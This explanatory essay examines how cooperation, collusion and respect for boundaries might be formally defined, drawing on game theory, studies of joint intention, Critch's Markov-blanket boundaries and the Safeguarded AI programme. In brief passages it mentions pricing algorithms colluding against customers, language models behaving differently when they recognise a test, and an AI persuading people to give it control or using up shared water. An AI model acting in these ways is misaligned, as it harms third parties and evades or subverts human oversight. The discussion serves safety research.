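The shopkeeper is missing from the mafia case because the game has only two players. Economists' models can also leave out people who are affected. When Apt and Schäfer analyse competition between firms, they define social welfare as the sum of the players' payoffs, and the players include the firms but not their customers. The "social optimum" is therefore the outcome that is best for the firms as a group, with higher prices than under competition, as in a cartel.

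GovAI calls the problem of improving joint welfare relatively well defined "for any given situation and set of agents". The set of agents is the difficult part, because someone has to choose it before applying any of the formulas. GovAI also warns that people and machines can use their skill at cooperating to exclude others.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) finds no universal definition of collusion, but says the word generally means secretive cooperation at the expense of others. Harm seems more essential than secrecy. *Collusion is just cooperation that you don't like* points out that friends who secretly plan a surprise party would not normally count as colluding, though they might if the guest of honour hated it. According to *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026), Foxabbott and colleagues proposed a definition in 2023 that requires neither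 secrecy nor intention. Under it, agents collude against a victim if their actions jointly benefit them at the victim's expense.

Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, give a formula for the harm. Let *w* be the welfare of a third party in one round, and let

*W*(*Q*) = Σₜ δᵗ⁻¹ *w*(*q*(*t*))

be its discounted total when the players follow the path of actions *Q*, where *q*(*t*) is what they do in round *t*. The players collude if two conditions hold. First, they keep to their path because each expects punishment for leaving it. Second, *W* is lower on that path than it would be if they played the one-shot Nash equilibrium in every round.

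Suppose that Ana and Ben own the only two petrol stations in a town and that "cooperate" means charging a high price. With δ = 1/2, either owner would gain 1 by undercutting the other and then lose 2 in a price war, so both keep their prices high. If local drivers get 0 a round at high prices and 5 at low ones, *W* is 0 instead of 10, and the owners are colluding. The total per round for owners and drivers together is 6 at high prices, down from 7 at low ones.

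Suppose instead that Ana and Ben run two fishing crews with the same payoffs as before, and "cooperate" means taking a small catch. Anglers on the shore get 5 a round when the catches are small and 0 when they are large. The crews use the same strategies and threats as the station owners, but *W* is now higher than it would be in the one-shot equilibrium, so they are not colluding. The two cases differ only in *w*, which is not part of the two-player game, so someone has to add it from outside.

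Such arrangements can arise without an agreement. Sivachandran and Paleja cite evidence that margins rose in two-station German petrol markets when both stations adopted pricing algorithms. To prevent this, they propose penalising a learning program according to how much a rival's deviation changes its behaviour. The penalty greatly reduced collusion in simulated price and quantity competition, but it contains no term for *W*. A program that retaliates against every defection would incur the full penalty whether it was setting petrol prices or limiting a catch, so the penalty could also destroy the fishing crews' useful restraint.

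A definition that requires punishment also misses some cases. If Ana and Ben are siblings who each give the other's payoff a weight above 1/3, they will charge high prices without any threat. Drivers pay just as much, but the arrangement does not meet Sivachandran and Paleja's definition. It does meet Foxabbott and colleagues' definition if the drivers count as victims.

Whether someone counts as a victim also depends on what their situation is compared with. Sivachandran and Paleja compare it with the one-shot equilibrium, which in the petrol example gives drivers the benefit of full competition. Workers who jointly refuse to work below a certain wage also gain at their employer's expense, since the employer would have paid less if the workers had competed with one another. Someone who wants to ban collusion but allow strikes has to explain why the drivers' loss counts and the employer's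 does not.

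## Does cooperation depend on intentions, or on the difference an agent makes?

Two strangers who happen to walk side by side down a street can make the same movements as two friends out for a walk, but most people would say that only the friends are doing something together. Many philosophers and psychologists attribute the difference to what people intend. Other researchers leave intentions out and compare what happened with what would have happened if a person had acted differently or been absent.

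### Intentions that mesh

The American philosopher Michael Bratman developed the best-known account based on intentions. *Joint Action Lecture 08* sets out the conditions that he gave in 1993. Ana and Ben share an intention to paint a house together if three things are true:

1. Ana intends that they paint it, and so does Ben.
2. Each intends that they paint it because of both these intentions, and by way of subplans that mesh.
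3. All of this is common knowledge between them.

Subplans mesh if people can carry them out together. If Ana plans to paint the whole house red and Ben plans to paint it all blue, their subplans don't mesh. If Ana cares only that the paint is red and Ben only that it's cheap, their subplans mesh, because a cheap red paint will suit both. The strangers on the street fail the first condition because neither intends that they walk together.

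The conditions do not exclude coercion. In a standard problem case, two people walk together while each points a gun at the other. The guns give each person a reason to keep intending that they walk together, so all three conditions can hold. Bratman wrote in 2014 that activity under coercion "seems ill-described as a cooperative activity", though it may still be a shared intentional activity. For cooperation he also requires that there be no coercion or deception, and he admitted that drawing the line there takes "a bit of linguistic legislation".

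The philosopher John Searle argued in 1990 that a shared intention implies cooperation. If he is right, Bratman's conditions are too weak, since the walkers with guns meet them without cooperating. But Searle's claim is hard to test without knowing what cooperation is. Philosophers also disagree about whether people who act together must be aware of doing so, and whether they must have made a commitment to each other. Bratman requires awareness but not commitment. *Joint Action Lecture 08* concludes that examples and intuitions cannot settle these questions.

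The lecture also argues that the intention view is circular. Its supporters define cooperation as action suitably related to shared intentions, and then explain people's ability to cooperate by their ability to form shared intentions. If another philosopher describes shared intentions differently, nobody can tell whether that philosopher disagrees with them about cooperation or is discussing something else.

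To avoid this circularity, the lecture describes cooperation without mentioning shared intentions. It imagines two married economists who sell a house and bring up children, always choosing the plan with the lowest total cost to the couple, regardless of who bears it. After they divorce, they still do some things together when both benefit, but each minimises only their own costs. The marriage seems more cooperative than the divorce, but two common definitions don't capture this difference. The first defines cooperation as paying a cost to benefit someone else, but while married, either economist would leave the hard work to the other if that lowered the total. The second defines it as mutually beneficial activity, which the couple engage in both before and after the divorce. The lecture therefore proposes that actions are cooperative to the extent that each person chooses them to minimise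 the total cost to everyone. This definition still refers to people's reasons, but not to common knowledge or any particular structure of intentions.

### Planning for a group

Kleiman-Weiner, Ho and colleagues (2016), in *Coordinate to cooperate or compete*, turned joint intention into a calculation. Each player imagines a group agent that controls both players and values outcomes by

*U*_G = *wU*₁ + (1 − *w*)*U*₂,

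where *U*₁ and *U*₂ are the players' own payoffs and *w*, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the first player. The group agent picks each pair of actions with a probability proportional to exp(β*Q*), where *Q* is the pair's expected value, including later rewards, and a higher β means fewer mistakes. Each player then carries out their own part of the group's plan.

In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma with *w* = 1/2, mutual cooperation is worth 3 to the group agent, mutual defection is worth 1, and the other two outcomes are worth 2 each. With β = 4, the value used in the study, the group agent picks mutual cooperation about 96 percent of the time. Including the outcome where only Ana cooperates, the probability that she cooperates is about 98 percent.

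Planning as a group is different from caring about the other player. In the stag hunt described earlier, two stag hunters get 2 each, a hare hunter always gets 1, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. If Ana values Ben's payoff as much as her own but expects him to hunt hare, she should hunt hare too, because their combined payoff is then 2 instead of 1. If she instead asks what the pair should do, the answer is that both should hunt stag.

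Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues connect their model with Bratman's meshing plans, because each player's plan includes what the other is to do. However, the model leaves out Bratman's common knowledge, since a player can imagine the group agent without knowing whether the other player does the same. The model also doesn't address coercion.

Sometimes two plans are equally good for the group. If one player has to walk around the other, the player who makes the detour earns 7 points and the other earns 9, and a group agent with *w* = 1/2 is indifferent about who makes it. In the model, players start with *w* = 1/2 and revise it after each round to fit what both did. A player who made the detour last time is then more likely to make it again, so a norm develops, though it may not be fair.

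About 50 pairs of people played each of four grid games in a test of the model, with each pair playing the same game for 30 rounds. Players lost a point for every attempted move and earned 10 for reaching a goal. The round ended as soon as anyone reached a goal, so both players could earn the 10 points only by arriving on the same turn. The full model inferred from earlier rounds whether a partner was planning for the group or for themselves, and predicted whether both would reach their goals in the next round. The table gives the correlations between predicted and actual rates of joint success.

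| Game | Full model | Only selfish planning | Only group planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination game A | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Coordination game B | 0.97 | 0.60 | 0.91 |
| Social dilemma C | 0.96 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Social dilemma D | 0.97 | −0.09 | −0.03 |

Some of the full model's success may come from using each pair's earlier rounds, since pairs that have cooperated often continue to do so. But the models with only one kind of planning did far worse in the social dilemmas, where people have to decide whether to cooperate at all.

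### Inferring who is cooperating

An observer can also use such a model to infer how someone is planning from what they do, which researchers call inverse planning. By Bayes' rule, the probability that Ben is planning for the group, given his action, is proportional to the prior probability that he is a group planner times the probability that a group planner would take that action. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma with β = 4, a group planner cooperates about 98 percent of the time and a selfish player about 2 percent. If Ana initially thinks Ben is equally likely to be either kind of player, seeing him cooperate once should make her 98 percent sure that he is planning for the group. Seeing him at Luigi's would tell her almost nothing, because he had reason to go there whichever kind of player he was.

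*Theory of Minds* (Shum, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) extended the method to three players, where an observer must also work out who is on whose side. Its 37 participants watched nine short scenes with three hunters, two stags and two hares. A hare was worth 1 point to whoever caught it. A stag took at least two hunters to catch and was worth 20 points, shared among them. At three moments in each scene, participants rated how likely each pair was to be cooperating. The model's ratings followed theirs closely, including in a scene where participants changed their minds after a single move, when a hunter who had seemed to be following another towards a stag turned back for a hare.

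Participants sometimes identified a team sooner than the model did, perhaps because the model started with all team structures equally likely, while people start out thinking cooperation is more likely than that. When participants predicted the hunters' next moves, the model's predictions correlated with theirs at above 0.7 and did better than those of a model without joint planning. Teammates in these scenes had to converge on the same place, so an observer who only watched which hunters were moving closer together might also have done fairly well. Shum and colleagues proposed future tests with doors and obstacles, where this method would fail.

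Inverse planning can only infer motives that the modeller has listed. If the only alternative to a group planner is a short-sighted selfish player, the model will classify a far-sighted selfish player as a cooperator.

### Minimising the sum of costs

The married economists in *Joint Action Lecture 08* add up their costs, and an experiment suggests that ordinary people do too. *Joint action planning* (Török, Stanciu and colleagues, 2020) reports on 40 people who worked in pairs at a large touchscreen. The first player chose a circle or a square and dragged it back to a starting point. The second player then had to fetch the matching shape on the other side of the screen. The researchers treated the length of each path as its cost and varied the two players' costs independently. For example, the square might be 20 centimetres away for the first player and 10 for the second, and the circle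 15 and 25. The circle is then better for the first player, but the square has the lower total, 30 centimetres against 40.

In 4,000 trials, people chose the option with less total work 80.9 percent of the time, and the option that divided the work more equally 51.8 percent of the time, barely above chance. Of the five statistical models compared, the one that combined both players' work fitted the choices best. In that model, if a shape required 100 pixels (about 5 centimetres) more work from the chooser than the alternative did, the odds of choosing it fell by 85 percent. The same increase in the partner's work lowered the odds by 73 percent. The uncertainty ranges of the two effects overlapped, so the study found no clear sign that people gave their own work more weight. When people failed to minimise the total, though, they more often favoured only themselves (23.5 percent of those trials)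 than only their partner (15.3 percent).

The result fits Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' group agent with equal weights. But the participants had instructions to finish each trial as quickly as possible, and the option with the shorter total path also let both of them leave the laboratory sooner. A participant who only wanted to leave early would have made much the same choices as one who cared about the pair. Török and colleagues suggest fixing the session length to separate the two explanations.

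### Comparing an agent with a selfish one

One might say that the participants' choices show no cooperation, whatever they intended, if selfish people would have made the same choices. Barnett, Wantlin and Adams (2026) built a measure on this kind of comparison in *Measuring Cooperation with Counterfactual Planning*. They object that researchers often rely on recognising cooperation when they see it, and that existing formal definitions lead to confusion and wrong conclusions. Their measure, designed for stochastic games, compares the outcome of an agent's actions with the outcome a self-interested agent would have brought about in a similar situation. It takes the other agents' behaviour as given and covers a chosen horizon in time and space.

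Holding the other agents' behaviour fixed makes it simple to calculate what a self-interested agent would have done. The others become part of the environment, so the calculation amounts to solving a Markov decision process, a standard problem in which a single agent moves through a series of states, and each action brings a reward and affects which state comes next.

Ana and Ben's prisoner's dilemma can illustrate the idea, assuming that the outcome to compare is the two players' total payoff. This calculation is not from Barnett and colleagues. If Ben cooperates, a selfish Ana would defect, for a total of 4. If she cooperates instead, the total is 6, so she scores 6 − 4 = 2. If Ben defects, a selfish Ana would also defect, for a total of 2. Cooperating would raise the total to 4, so she would again score 2. In both cases, she scores zero if she defects.

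Now let them play three rounds, with Ben cooperating until Ana defects and defecting from then on. The only thing Ana needs to know about the state of the game is whether she has defected yet, and one can find the selfish plan by working backwards:

- **Round three:** if she has not yet defected, defecting earns her 4 and cooperating 3, so she should defect.
- **Round two:** cooperating earns her 3 now and 4 later, and defecting earns her 4 now and 1 later, so she should cooperate.
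- **Round one:** cooperating earns her 3 now and 7 later, and defecting earns her 4 now and 2 later, so she should cooperate.

A selfish Ana would therefore cooperate twice and then defect. The next table compares this plan, and the corresponding plans for shorter horizons, with always cooperating.

| Horizon | Selfish plan | Total under the selfish plan | Total if Ana always cooperates | Score per round |
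|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 round | Defect | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 rounds | Cooperate, defect | 10 | 12 | 1 |
| 3 rounds | Cooperate, cooperate, defect | 16 | 18 | 2/3 |

If there is always an even chance of another round, the payoffs in the previous section imply that a selfish Ana would never defect, so her cooperation scores zero. Ana does the same thing in all these cases, but she appears less cooperative as the evaluator's horizon gets longer.

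Her score also depends on how Ben would have responded if she had defected. If he would have kept cooperating, a selfish Ana would have defected in every round, so her cooperation scores 2 a round at any horizon. An evaluator can't tell whether he would have from a record in which both players always cooperate. Applying the measure therefore requires a model of how the others would have responded, as well as a list of their actions. Such a model is easy to get if the others are programs that the evaluator can run again, but much harder if they are people.

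On this reading, the taxpayer from the earlier hard cases scores zero, which seems right, because a selfish person would also pay to avoid the penalty. Ana also scores zero for meeting Ben at Luigi's, because a selfish person who wanted company would go there too. Anyone who counts coordination as cooperation will think the measure misses some cooperation.

Barnett and colleagues applied their measure to a wide range of behaviours in mixed-motive social dilemmas and predator-prey simulations, and concluded that it is useful for building cooperative systems. One advantage is that developers can use it without settling what a program intends, but they cannot tell from the score why an agent cooperated. The Cooperative AI Foundation also points out that language models sometimes behave differently when they recognise a test. It prefers to test the separate capabilities and propensities that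 lead to cooperation.

Another approach measures constructive interdependence, which is how much teammates depend on each other's actions to reach a shared goal. Researchers usually score teams of people and AI systems by whether they complete the task, but a team can score well with little teamwork. In a simulated kitchen, an AI and a person might each cook whole soups alone, or the AI might chop vegetables that the person then puts in the pot. Both teams could serve the same number of soups, but the second would score higher on interdependence. That would not necessarily make it the better team, since two good cooks may be right to work separately.

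### Helping and hindering

Intentions and effects differ most clearly when someone tries to help and fails, or helps by accident. In *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg give the example of a young child who wants to help with the shopping but slows the parent down. The researchers tested how people combine intentions and effects.

In their animations, a red figure tries to reach a star in limited time, and a blue figure that can move boxes tries to help or hinder it. Their model infers blue's intention by inverse planning. To estimate the difference blue made, it removes blue, simulates red's journey many times with some randomness, and counts how often the outcome changes. It then predicts how responsible people will hold blue for red's success or failure:

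Responsibility = *a* + *b*₁ × Intention + *b*₂ × Difference.

"Intention" is how sure people are that blue wanted the outcome that occurred, and "Difference" is how sure they are that it would not have occurred without blue. In the first experiment, 200 people watched 30 scenes. Separate groups of 50 rated blue's intention, what would have happened without blue, blue's effort, and blue's responsibility. In the second, 150 people watched 24 scenes in which the figures reasoned about each other. Blue might, for instance, pick up a box as if to clear the way and then leave it there. The researchers used the average ratings of intention and difference to predict responsibility, with these correlations:

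| Predictors | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Intention and difference | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Intention only | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Difference only | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Visible features, such as steps taken | 0.65 | 0.50 |

People seem to consider both intentions and the difference an agent makes, but not in fixed proportions. Intention had a weight of 0.69 and difference a weight of 0.25 in the first experiment, compared with 0.38 and 0.55 in the second. We can illustrate the effect by putting assumed ratings of 90 for "clearly yes" and 10 for "clearly no" into the two fitted formulas.

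| Red succeeds, and blue … | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| meant to help and made the difference | 87 | 89 |
| meant to help but wasn't needed | 67 | 45 |
| meant to hinder but made the difference | 32 | 59 |
| meant to hinder and made no difference | 12 | 15 |

The first formula assigns more credit to a well-meaning helper who wasn't needed than to an accidental one, and the second reverses that order. The combined formula best predicted the judgments of 30 of the 50 people who rated responsibility in the first experiment, but only 14 of 50 in the second. Wu and colleagues suggest that people in the second experiment were less certain about both intentions and alternatives, and so may have differed in which they relied on.

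The participants rated responsibility, which is not quite the same as helping or cooperating. Someone can think the child is blameless for the slow shopping trip and still deny that the child helped. Helping seems to require making a difference, because someone whose attempt changes nothing has only tried to help. Cooperating seems to depend more on intention. If Ana and Ben search a wood together for a lost dog and a stranger finds it first, they have cooperated although they made no difference. If a burglar scares the dog back home, the burglar has helped them but has not cooperated with them. Definitions of "help" and "cooperate" could therefore both use intentions and the difference an agent makes, but they would have to combine them differently.

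### The choice of baseline

Wu and colleagues compare what happened with what would have happened if the agent were absent, whereas Barnett and colleagues compare it with what would have happened if a selfish agent had been in its place. The two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions. For example, a baker who sells bread only to make money makes a large difference by the first comparison, because the village would have no bread without her. She makes no difference by the second, because a selfish baker would have sold the same bread.

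Even in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a change of baseline can turn a neutral act into a harmful one. If Ben cooperates, Ana's possible scores, measured again by the total payoff, are:

| Ana compared with … | Total under the baseline | Score if she cooperates | Score if she defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| a selfish player | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| someone who tosses a coin | 5 | 1 | −1 |
| someone who always cooperates | 6 | 0 | −2 |

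Cooperation scores 2 higher than defection in every row, so all of these baselines rank Ana's options the same way. The choice of baseline matters when judging whether she was cooperative or comparing her with a player in another game.

Comparisons that change one agent at a time also fail when several agents would each have been enough. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* discusses the makers of three Covid vaccines, AstraZeneca, Pfizer and Moderna. If any two could have supplied the world without the third, each seems to have made no difference, yet together they obviously did. A common remedy is the Shapley value from game theory, which averages what each agent adds when it joins the others, over every possible order of joining. If a single vaccine would have been enough, only the first company to join adds anything. Each comes first in a third of the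 orders, so each gets a third of the credit.

*Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses Shapley values to measure an agent's effect on how certain its teammates' decisions become and how well their preferences align. It calls these measurements Intended Cooperation Values. An agent can benefit its team by making the next step obvious to the others or by keeping their options open. Despite the name, the values measure an agent's influence, which a program can have without intending anything in Bratman's sense.

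People do not stick to one baseline either. Stefania Pighin, Ruth Byrne and Katya Tentori asked players of the prisoner's dilemma, the stag hunt and Chicken how things could have turned out differently. *New paper on counterfactual thoughts about cooperation in social dilemmas* reports that the players tended to imagine a different decision by the other player. In Wu and colleagues' third experiment, 100 people judged scenes in which red failed, and half of them had also seen an earlier round between the same two figures. Those who had seen it held red more responsible (72.7 out of 100, against 44.0 for the others), apparently because red should have learned what to expect from blue. To predict these ratings, the researchers changed the baseline from a world without blue to one in which red had different beliefs about blue.

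Wu and colleagues leave open how people choose a baseline, but they list other candidates, including a "reasonable" person in the agent's place. The law uses a similar comparison, and it is probably closer to everyday judgment than a comparison with a selfish player. But calculating a score this way requires first specifying what a reasonable person would do. Ana's defection in the prisoner's dilemma harms the group if a reasonable person would cooperate, and is neutral if a reasonable person would defect. The score therefore depends on a norm of cooperation that has to come from outside the formula.

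## Can leaving others alone be defined as respect for a boundary?

Leaving someone alone looks easier to define than cooperating with them. To check whether Ana has left Ben alone, one might only need to know where Ben ends and the rest of the world begins. Some AI safety researchers therefore want AI systems to respect the boundaries of people and other living things, and would put off the harder task of specifying everything that people value.

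The AI researcher Andrew Critch set out the idea in a series of posts. In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, Critch (2022) uses "boundary" to mean a layer that physically or cognitively separates a living system from its environment, and whose existence isn't just a matter of the system's opinion. His examples include a cell membrane, a person's skin, a garden fence, a computer network's firewall and a national border.

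Critch argues that game theory needs the concept of a boundary to explain bargaining. Nash's solution depends on a disagreement point, the payoffs players get if talks fail. When Ana and Ben shared 100 hours in a workshop and had nothing to fall back on, the solution gave them 50 hours each. If Ana could work for 20 hours in her own shed when talks fail, the solution would give her 60 hours and Ben 40. But if Ben can threaten to burn down the shed, her fallback drops to zero and they are back to 50 each. Ana's fallback is well defined only if something protects it, such as a lock or a norm against threats.

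### A cell and its membrane

Critch's mathematics starts from the Markov blanket, a set of variables that screens off one part of a model from another. Anyone who knows the blanket's state learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside.

Suppose a cell's membrane has a receptor that detects whether there is sugar outside and is right 90 percent of the time. A gene inside the cell is on with probability 0.9 if the receptor is active and 0.1 if it isn't. If we know only that there is sugar outside, the probability that the gene is on is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If we know only that there is no sugar, it is 0.18. But if we know that the receptor is active, the probability is 0.9 whether or not there is sugar. The receptor is therefore a Markov blanket between the sugar and the gene. With *V* for the inside, *E* for the outside and *B* for the blanket, the condition is Pr(*V*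 | *B*, *E*) = Pr(*V* | *B*).

A living system also changes over time. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* starts with two chains of events, one in which a person influences their own later states and one in which the environment does the same, and then places a boundary between them. Critch divides the whole world at each moment *t* into four parts:

- *V*, the viscera, is the interior, such as the cell's genes.
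- *P*, the passive boundary, is the part that the environment mainly controls, such as the receptors. It works like perception.
- *A*, the active boundary, is the part that the interior mainly controls, such as the pumps that expel waste. It works like action.
- *E* is the environment.

If the boundary is perfect, the environment affects the interior only through *P*, and the interior affects the environment only through *A*. Real boundaries leak, so Critch measures the leaks in both directions:

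Infiltration = Agg *I*(*V*ₜ₊₁, *A*ₜ₊₁ ; *E*ₜ | *V*ₜ, *A*ₜ, *P*ₜ)

Exfiltration = Agg *I*(*P*ₜ₊₁, *E*ₜ₊₁ ; *V*ₜ | *A*ₜ, *P*ₜ, *E*ₜ)

Here *I*(*X* ; *Y* | *Z*) is the number of bits that *X* reveals about *Y* to someone who already knows *Z*, and Agg combines the values for all time steps, for example by taking their average or maximum.

Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin to decide whether to inject a cell with poison or water, using a needle that bypasses the cell's receptors. If the cell's interior then shows with certainty which liquid was injected, the infiltration in that step is 1 bit. If the interior indicates the right liquid only 90 percent of the time, the infiltration is about 0.53 bits. A scanner that read Ben's thoughts without his saying or doing anything would cause exfiltration.

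But if the experimenter injects poison every time, the infiltration is zero even though the cell dies, because a liquid that never varies carries no information. The correlation index for cooperation had the same flaw, since it gave a score of zero to players who always cooperate. One remedy is to ask what would have happened to the cell if the needle had held water, which requires a causal model as well as a record of events. Another is to calculate the infiltration over a wider range of possible histories, but then someone has to choose the range.

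Critch adds that a living system makes decisions that keep it going. He describes these decisions with a decision rule, which takes the present state of *V*, *A* and *P* and gives probabilities for the next state of *V* and *A*. The rule does not take the environment's state as an input, so it can predict the system perfectly only if there is no infiltration.

The decision rule also lets Critch distinguish crossing a boundary from violating it. When two single-celled organisms open their membranes to exchange DNA, material crosses both boundaries. If each organism opened up by following its own decision rule, neither has violated the other's boundary. Critch speculates, without proof, that respect for boundaries tends to emerge wherever living systems interact, because outsiders can detect a boundary more easily than a preference. This would make boundaries salient in Schelling's sense.

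### The deontic sufficiency hypothesis

The researcher David Dalrymple, who writes online as davidad, gave boundaries a central place in a plan for safe AI. In the plan, people and AI systems build a mathematical model of the world, and a program checks an AI's proposed behaviour against it before anyone lets the AI act. The program needs a formal specification of what the AI must not do. In December 2022 davidad, in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, proposed the deontic sufficiency hypothesis, which claims that such a specification exists. It says that there is a set of features of finite histories in the world-model, each with a value in (−∞, 0], that meets three conditions:

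1. Humans can understand the features.
2. If all the features are near 0, people can be reasonably confident that existential safety, roughly the survival of humanity, is highly probable.
3. With technology that science can reach, it is feasible, with high probability, to bring all the features to 0.

*Safety First* reports Dalrymple's analogy that someone who knows nothing about music can still protect their hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. If *L* is the loudest level in a history, the feature could be min(0, 80 − *L*). It is 0 for a concert that peaks at 75 decibels and −15 for one that peaks at 95, regardless of how good the music is.

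Dalrymple expresses the hope as a chain of implications:

All principles that humanity's CEV would endorse ⇒ *Q* ⇒ Don't Kill Everyone

CEV stands for coherent extrapolated volition, which is roughly what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. *Q*, the property that the hypothesis needs, requires much less than everything people value, but enough to rule out catastrophe. Dalrymple expects *Q* to combine many properties, including a minimum of good things, such as enough resources for everyone to live at least as well as before. *Q* would require more than leaving people alone. He was optimistic about finding *Q* largely because of work on boundaries by Critch and the mathematician Scott Garrabrant.

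The hypothesis is only that some suitable set of features exists, so showing that boundaries are inadequate would not refute it. *Getting traction on the deontic feasibility hypothesis* raises a more general objection, doubting that any finite list of duties could ensure safety. This worry seems serious for a capable AI that searches through a vast number of plans, because it may find a harmful one that the list doesn't cover. Dalrymple's partial answer is to limit how long anyone relies on the list. *Safety First* describes him as optimistic about constraints that would hold for a few weeks, and warns that depending on a partial solution for decades could be risky. But his original post suggests that the founders might let the main system run for decades.

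### Consent, persuasion, rescue and shared resources

A machine that simply minimised infiltration would stop a surgeon from removing a tumour. Critch's decision rule avoids this, because a patient who asks for the operation has opened their own boundary. But the rule describes how people actually decide, including under pressure. If Ana threatens Ben until he agrees to something, the threat reaches him through his eyes and ears, and his own decision rule produces the agreement. Bratman had to add a separate condition to exclude coercion from his definition of cooperation, and a definition of consent would need one too, along with rules about when and how to ask.

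Persuasion doesn't count as infiltration under the formula, because words enter through the passive boundary. A warning, an advertisement and a fraud all score zero. Everyday norms are stricter than this. Critch describes a man called Cory who imagines punching his friend David, in a culture where people keep such thoughts to themselves. Cory's silence protects David from feeling threatened, and Critch calls this an information boundary. But if Cory spoke, the formula would treat his words as ordinary perception.

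Suppose Ben is lying unconscious on a railway line. If Ana must never cross a boundary without permission, she has to leave him there. If she should keep boundaries intact, she ought to drag him off, because a train would destroy Ben's. The definition of a boundary doesn't determine which rule she should follow. She could consider what Ben would decide if he were awake, but that requires a model of Ben, which his boundary alone doesn't provide.

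Dalrymple accepted some consequences of this kind. According to *Safety First*, he thought that his plan probably could not stop people dying of cancer, because cancer develops inside the Markov blanket, but that it could protect them from violence and pandemics. *«Boundaries» for formalizing an MVP morality* quotes his idea of a "night watchman" that can threaten force but perhaps only defends boundaries, including those of aggressors. This watchman would stop someone from pushing Ben onto the line, but might do nothing if Ben fell by accident.

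Shared resources are difficult for this definition because they lie outside everyone's boundary. The two fishing crews can deplete their lake without touching each other's boats or bodies, and a fence across the lake would help only if it also stopped the fish. Critch's framework includes a living system's need for a sufficiently hospitable environment, but this requirement is separate from non-interference. Dalrymple's plan likewise allows for a few extra tasks, such as supplying clean water.

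Non-interference is a poor definition of respect in all four cases. The deontic sufficiency hypothesis requires less than a good definition, because *Q* only has to prevent catastrophe. An AI that blocked operations or left Ben on the railway line would be terrible, but humanity could survive it. Persuasion and shared resources are more serious problems for the hypothesis, because an AI might talk people into giving it control, or use up the water they depend on, without any infiltration.

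### Agents that move

*Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (Demski, 2023) presents an objection by Sam Eisenstat that applies even to the cell. Suppose a model has one variable for each small region of space at each moment, and the cell swims left or right depending on where it detects sugar. A Markov blanket is a fixed set of variables, so one that surrounds only the left region will miss the cell whenever the cell goes right, and one that surrounds both regions will also contain water outside the cell. Watching which way the cell goes doesn't help, because a blanket describes how the variables depend on one another before anyone knows their values.

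A modeller could avoid this by using a variable for "the cell, wherever it is". But Demski pointed out that such a model already identifies the cell, so nobody needs a Markov blanket to find it.

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, replied that a blanket can consist of quantities calculated from the model's basic variables, not just the basic variables themselves. One such quantity is the temperature of the skin, wherever the skin is. Demski then withdrew the argument, because it had assumed that a blanket must fit neatly into a causal model. Wentworth accepted that the simplest version of the theory lacks an account of where the agent is.

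The reply creates a problem for Critch's proposal in particular, because Critch needs to distinguish perception from action, and both are causal notions. If the blanket consists of quantities with no clear place in a causal model, it is hard to tell which are inputs and which are outputs. One suggestion in the discussion was to build a second, higher-level causal model and match changes in it to changes in the physical one. That could work, but someone would first have to decide what the higher-level model contains.

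According to *Criticism of Markov blankets as «boundaries» from Abram Demski*, Demski wanted a mathematical definition of "trying not to violate another agent's boundary". Before withdrawing the argument, he said that no existing framework seemed to provide one, though nothing in principle prevented it. The word "trying" would bring back the intentions that a measure of information flow leaves out.

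Even a method that found every boundary would not show which ones deserve protection. *Understanding Agency through Markov Blankets* notes that a rock has a clear boundary, usually a more durable one than an animal's. Critch excludes rocks by requiring that the system make decisions that keep it going, but a cancer cell also has a membrane and behaves in ways that preserve it. Someone has to decide that the patient's boundary matters and the cancer cell's does not, because this does not follow from any of the formulas.

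### The Safeguarded AI programme

Dalrymple took his wider plan to the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backed a programme called Safeguarded AI with £59 million. Boundaries do not seem to have become part of the programme's methods. As an example of a safety specification, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) instead gives an upper limit on the probability that an AI controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. Like the counterfactual measures of cooperation, this specification depends on a baseline. If an AI already runs a power grid, "doing nothing" could mean a blackout, and many careless actions would look harmless by comparison.

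The programme has since moved further from social concepts. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (November 2025) explained that it had dropped a planned £18 million machine-learning project because Dalrymple now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities anyway. He later became an adviser, and Nora Ammann took over as programme director. Her *Safeguarded AI* (2026) describes tools that help people and AI systems write mathematical models and check proofs about them, with cybersecurity as the first application. It still mentions limits on harm relative to doing nothing, but it does not use Critch's boundaries. None of the 22 theory projects listed on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page has "boundary" or "Markov blanket" in its title.

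By 2026, the programme had published no test of whether an AI can detect and respect a person's boundary in Critch's sense. The closest practical idea was a formally verified firewall, which Dalrymple named in 2025 as his leading candidate for a demonstration. A firewall is one of Critch's examples of a boundary, but it is much easier to specify than a person's boundary because engineers decide in advance which computers are inside it and which messages may pass.

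## Do concepts such as cooperation have exact definitions at all?

In 2023, the AI safety researcher Vojtěch Kovařík argued, with low confidence, that the concept of cooperation may be too irregular for any short formula to fit it everywhere, because nobody decided beforehand what the word should cover. Engineers can write an exact specification for a firewall because they do decide beforehand what it protects.

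### The argument from a messy history

Kovařík tells an invented but plausible story about how the word spread. People developed practices that made their dealings with one another go better, and at some point somebody called one of these practices "cooperation". Others then used the word for practices that seemed similar, and later speakers for practices similar to those. It now covers one or more clusters of cases, each of which is a kind of behaviour in a kind of situation. The argument has four steps:

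1. Which cases the word covers depends partly on which comparisons people happened to draw.
2. The resulting concept therefore has a complicated boundary.
3. A formula that fits the concept everywhere must be complicated enough to reproduce those accidents.
4. Any simple formula will therefore probably fail in some settings.

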